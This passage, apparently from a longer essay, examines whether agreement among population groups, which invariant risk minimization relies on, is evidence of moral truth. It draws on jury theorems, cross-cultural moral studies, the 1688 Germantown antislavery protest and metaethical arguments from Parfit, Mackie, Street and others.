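If IRM works as intended and every training group and held-out population shares a verdict, such as that stealing from a friend is wrong, the next population will probably share it too. Whether the verdict is also more likely to be true depends on why the groups agree.

### When agreement is evidence

If several witnesses who have never met describe the same car, the simplest explanation is that they all saw it. A similar argument can be made when people with different religions, laws and interests condemn the same act. Their agreement is hard to explain by any one background, and the wrongness of the act seems a better explanation.

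In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave the argument a mathematical form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns majority votes between two answers, and its premises are that the voters are competent and independent. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is right with probability

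$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose each voter independently has probability $p$ of being right. For $p=0.6$, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and 98% with 101. But for $p=0.4$, a majority of 101 voters is right only 2% of the time. A large group amplifies whatever tendency its members have, and $p$ may well be below one half where a prejudice is widespread.

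The theorem also assumes that one of the answers is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its "main metaphysical assumption". Agreement therefore can't prove that there are moral truths, and can at most help to find them if they exist.

IRM looks for agreement between groups rather than individuals. Suppose that each group is right about 70% of questions, that the groups err independently, and that a given act is as likely to be wrong as acceptable before anyone has judged it. If $n$ groups all give the same verdict, it is correct with probability

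$$\frac{0.7^n}{0.7^n+0.3^n}.$$

With five groups, this is already 98.6%.

### A shared cause of error

Now suppose that the groups' errors are not independent. All the groups have the same disposition, which they inherited or learned from a common source, and it points to the right verdict on 80% of questions. Each group follows it five times out of six and otherwise gives the opposite verdict. A single group is still right 70% of the time, because $0.8\times\tfrac56+0.2\times\tfrac16=0.7$. But the probability that a unanimous verdict is correct is now

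$$\frac{0.8+0.2\,t}{1+t},\qquad t=\left(\tfrac15\right)^n.$$

| Number of groups that agree | Probability of a correct verdict, independent errors | Probability of a correct verdict, shared disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 80% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 80% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Two or three groups are enough to show which judgment the disposition produces. Adding more groups only confirms this and gives no evidence about whether the judgment is right. Dietrich and List (2004) prove a general result of this kind in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If all jurors rely on the same evidence, then as the jury grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 100%.

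Once twenty groups with the disposition have agreed, one group without it adds more evidence than any number of further groups with it. If this outside group is right 70% of the time and agrees with the twenty, the probability that the twenty groups' verdict is correct rises from 80% to 90%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 63%. If the outside group is right 90% of the time and disagrees, the probability falls to 31%, so the outside group is more likely to be right than the other twenty. We can't reach this conclusion using IRM, because we can't tell from the labels which groups' errors have a common cause.

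Recruiting more widely is not enough to find independent groups. In a 2016 working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In moral judgment, for example, people who hear each other's arguments may correct some mistakes but also come to share others. People who have never been in contact make their mistakes independently, but they may lack information that the others have.

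### What populations share and where they differ

Some of the broadest evidence for shared values comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for attitudes to seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Of 962 observations, 961 presented the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed dominance.

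This near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks. The records showed approval of respect for property in 90% of the societies but approval of fair division in only 15%. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven values. Curry and colleagues attribute much of the missing evidence to patchy records, which is plausible because better-documented societies showed more of the values. But their coding rules also favoured approval, since merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a positive judgment.

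The study also recorded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not what it did when two values conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family. UniMoral's dilemmas are mostly such conflicts, so six populations could share all seven values and still disagree about whether a police officer should arrest his cousin. Societies also differed in who could own what, and some allowed slavery, so "Respect other people's property" would be an invariant rule that protects slaveholders in those societies.

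The 60 societies are also not independent sources of evidence, because cultures borrow from their neighbours and inherit from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues chose a sample that reduces the problem but acknowledge that it doesn't remove it. They explain the agreement by proposing that natural selection and culture produced solutions to the same problems of cooperation everywhere. If they are right, the agreement across all 60 societies has a common cause, as in the example of the shared disposition.

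Specific verdicts vary more across populations. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from volunteers in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

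Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences, and most preferences differed in strength between clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, than in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people crossing legally over jaywalkers seemed equally strong in all three. A strict test of invariance would therefore keep these two and reject the preference for humans over pets, which is weaker in the Southern cluster. This comparison exaggerates the differences, because the clusters were built from the same preferences, but it still shows that equal strength across groups is a poor guide to moral importance.

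The same website also offered three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save five. In Switch, a man can divert a trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can divert it onto a track where a worker's body will stop it. In Footbridge, he can stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

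However, support varied considerably between countries. It averaged 51% for Footbridge, so most participants in some countries would push the man and most in others wouldn't. Under exact IRM, this variation would count as instability, although a model with group intercepts might preserve the order. The volunteers were also more alike than the populations of their countries. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men, who probably read many of the same websites wherever they live.

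Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, studied people with much less in common. They told short stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, a rural Western community and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. In the stories, somebody hit a person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. The stories varied in whether the act was deliberate or accidental, or in whether the person had a motive. Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were five times as high when the act was intentional. The factor was 20 for theft but only 1.5 for food taboos.

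Two societies, the Himba and the people of Yasawa, showed no significant overall effect of intent. With about 32 participants per society, the study could have missed a small effect, but in Yasawa intent had no effect in any of the four stories. By contrast, people in every society, including Yasawa, largely excused hitting someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

If a researcher used only large industrial societies as environments, the importance of intent would look close to invariant. Barrett and colleagues mention that such agreement could be misleading because large societies have recently borrowed moral and legal ideas from each other. Adding Yasawa would show that the importance of intent varies, but IRM would then discount the difference between poisoning a well deliberately and by accident, which courts and most moral philosophers consider essential. Cognition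 and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a reply to the study, adds that taking account of intentions can be universal even if it appears differently in different cultures. IRM would miss such a universal because it compares only verdicts.

### Shared tendencies that may be mistakes

A moral model isn't necessarily better for agreeing with people. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues compared language models' verdicts with those of human participants and reported "agreement" instead of "accuracy" to avoid implying that more agreement is better. Populations share several tendencies that some ethicists reject.

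People disagree about whether it is right to favour relatives. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment on Curry and colleagues, mentions utilitarian friends who think a stranger's suffering matters as much as a brother's, and that evolution explains why nearly everybody feels otherwise. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose his wife. Williams thought such attachments are part of what makes life worth living, so a morality without them would be defective.

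Bloom also notes that no culture is morally indifferent to sexual behaviour such as masturbation and homosexuality. He thinks much of sexual morality is an accident, in which disgust that evolved for other purposes becomes attached to sex. Other psychologists think sexual morality reflects beliefs about harm, including harm to oneself. People would then have a reason for their judgments, but that reason wouldn't make the judgments correct if the beliefs about harm were false.

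The preference for saving the young is widespread too, but the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Defenders of the preference can answer that a child has more years to lose and has not yet had the chances an older person has had. In the same data, volunteers also spared executives more often than homeless people, a preference few people would defend. The preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality, which suggests that living in an unequal society partly causes it. Almost all populations live in unequal societies, so inequality is a plausible example of a shared cause of error.

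The trolley results give some support to the hope behind IRM. Peter Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that people resist pushing the man because evolution made them averse to violence at close quarters, and that this aversion has no moral significance. Many Kantian philosophers disagree, since pushing him uses a person as a mere means. The Loop version helps separate the two explanations because it uses the worker's body as a means, as Footbridge does, but requires no physical force. Support for the sacrifice falls by 9 points from Switch to Loop and by another 21 from Loop to Footbridge, so most of the reluctance seems to come from the force.

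The smaller drop was also about the same size in all countries with large samples, while the larger one varied. So the influence that philosophers defend varies less across cultures than the one that is harder to defend, which is the pattern IRM relies on. The separation is only rough, because people find it hard to say whether the death in Loop is intended. One favourable example also doesn't establish a rule.

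### The Germantown protest

In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local Quaker meeting a protest against slavery. They appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated, whatever their descent or colour, and reminded readers of their own fear of being captured at sea and sold as slaves in Turkey. Hardly anyone today doubts that the four men were right, but the local meeting passed the protest to a higher one, and the yearly meeting eventually declined to give a judgment. The yearly meeting in Philadelphia did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776.

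Suppose a researcher had collected moral labels from five groups of colonists at the time, that 95% of the Germantown group and 5% of each other group called slaveholding wrong, and that the groups agreed about everything else. ERM with equal weights would have predicted 23%. IRMv1 with a very strong penalty would have predicted 50%, for the same reason as in the example about getting a job for a relative, which matches neither the majority's view nor the correct one. Without the Germantown group, IRM would have treated the acceptance of slavery as invariant, just as it would treat the condemnation of slavery today.

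The most important missing group is the enslaved people, who knew best what slavery was like and had no say in the meeting. Including them would have been a better remedy than any penalty. But it would have exposed the disagreement without resolving it, because IRM removes any view that only one group holds, whether it is a prejudice or an insight.

Decades of argument among Quakers changed their verdict on slavery between 1688 and 1776. As Talat and colleagues argue, averaging existing judgments can't replace such debate.

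### What the main philosophical positions imply

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), predicted that people would come to have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He accepted that deep disagreement under these ideal conditions would make it hard to claim that we can recognise moral truths.

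Raters who spend a minute on each case are far from meeting these conditions, so on this view neither their agreement nor their disagreement is much evidence about moral truth. A minority's verdict deserves less weight only if the minority is worse informed or more biased. In 1688, the majority had the more obvious source of bias, because some members of the meeting profited from slavery. A researcher who accepts Parfit's view should therefore record whether raters stand to gain from a practice and how much they know about it, rather than treat all groups as equally good judges.

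J. L. Mackie drew the opposite conclusion from disagreement in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He observed that scientists also disagree, but usually because they lack evidence about something that exists independently of them. Moral codes seem to differ because people live differently. For example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the reverse. Mackie thought this explained the differences better than the idea that some societies perceive moral facts and others perceive them badly.

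Realists commonly reply that societies share basic principles and apply them to different circumstances. Mackie answered that people often judge particular acts by immediate feeling, not by applying a principle. On his view, no act is objectively right or wrong, so the verdicts IRM keeps are no truer than those it discards. They only show where different ways of life overlap. A researcher who discarded the Germantown verdict would lose no moral truth, but couldn't justify the choice as removing an error.

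Sharon Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) applies to moral agreement. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, including their belief that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A realist must explain how this influence relates to independent moral truths. If there is no relation, our values would be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. If the realist says that selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truths, that is a scientific claim, and a simpler explanation is that caring for one's children led to more surviving descendants, whether or not it was right.

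In the earlier example, the shared disposition was right 80% of the time. Street argues that a realist has no reason to assume it does better than chance. At 50%, a unanimous verdict is correct half the time, however many groups agree.

Street rejects moral realism but not morality. She thinks what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, once those values are consistent. On this view, the four men in Germantown could be right by their own standards, and so could members of the meeting who opposed them, unless the opponents' verdict conflicted with other things they valued. In their protest, the four men claimed there was such a conflict, between owning slaves and the rule about treating others as oneself. Deleting the minority's verdict would remove the evidence that the majority's verdict conflicted with its other values.

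David Enoch offered a realist reply in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010). He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection pushed people towards many moral beliefs that are roughly true, because it favored beliefs that helped them survive, even though it never responded to moral truth itself. Critics object that the reply assumes a moral claim to defend moral knowledge. Enoch's defenders can answer that we also can't show our eyes are reliable without trusting some of what we see. Even if the reply succeeds, it gives the most reason to trust agreement on matters close to survival, such as not killing members of one's own group. It gives less reason to trust a shared hostility to outsiders, which may also have helped people survive.

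Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), accept part of Street's argument and use it against partiality. They argue that evolution easily explains why people favour relatives and their own group, but not why anyone would conclude that everyone's good matters equally, so that conclusion is more likely to come from reasoning. If they are right, researchers should sometimes trust a minority's impartial verdict more than a universal preference for one's own relatives and group, which is nearly the reverse of what IRM does.

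For relativists, a moral judgment is true or false only relative to some set of standards. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), traced these standards to implicit agreements among the members of a group. If 80% of one group and 40% of another say it is wrong to get a job for a relative, both majorities may be correct about what their own group requires. Removing the difference would then remove part of both moralities, and what remained might give too little guidance for anybody to live by. David Wong takes a middle position in *Natural Moralities* (2006), arguing that any adequate morality has to make cooperation possible, which rules some moralities out, but that more than one can meet this requirement. On his view, IRM might find the limits that all adequate moralities share, but not the rest of what any particular morality requires.

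Relativists have more difficulty with dissenters inside a group. If the Quaker community's standards had simply permitted slavery, the four men would have been mistaken by those standards. A relativist can say they were right only by claiming that the community's deeper commitments already condemned slavery. A researcher would have to study the dissenters' reasons to check that claim, and a dataset of verdicts doesn't contain them.

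The people whose verdicts IRM would use don't generally seem to be relativists. In one of Barrett and colleagues' stories, a man hits a weak person because he believes, unlike the rest of his community, that toughening people up in this way is praiseworthy. None of the ten societies accepted his belief as an excuse, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that some weak form of moral objectivism may be close to universal. Mackie would have agreed that people everywhere believe in objective values in their ordinary moral thinking, but he considered this belief a mistake.
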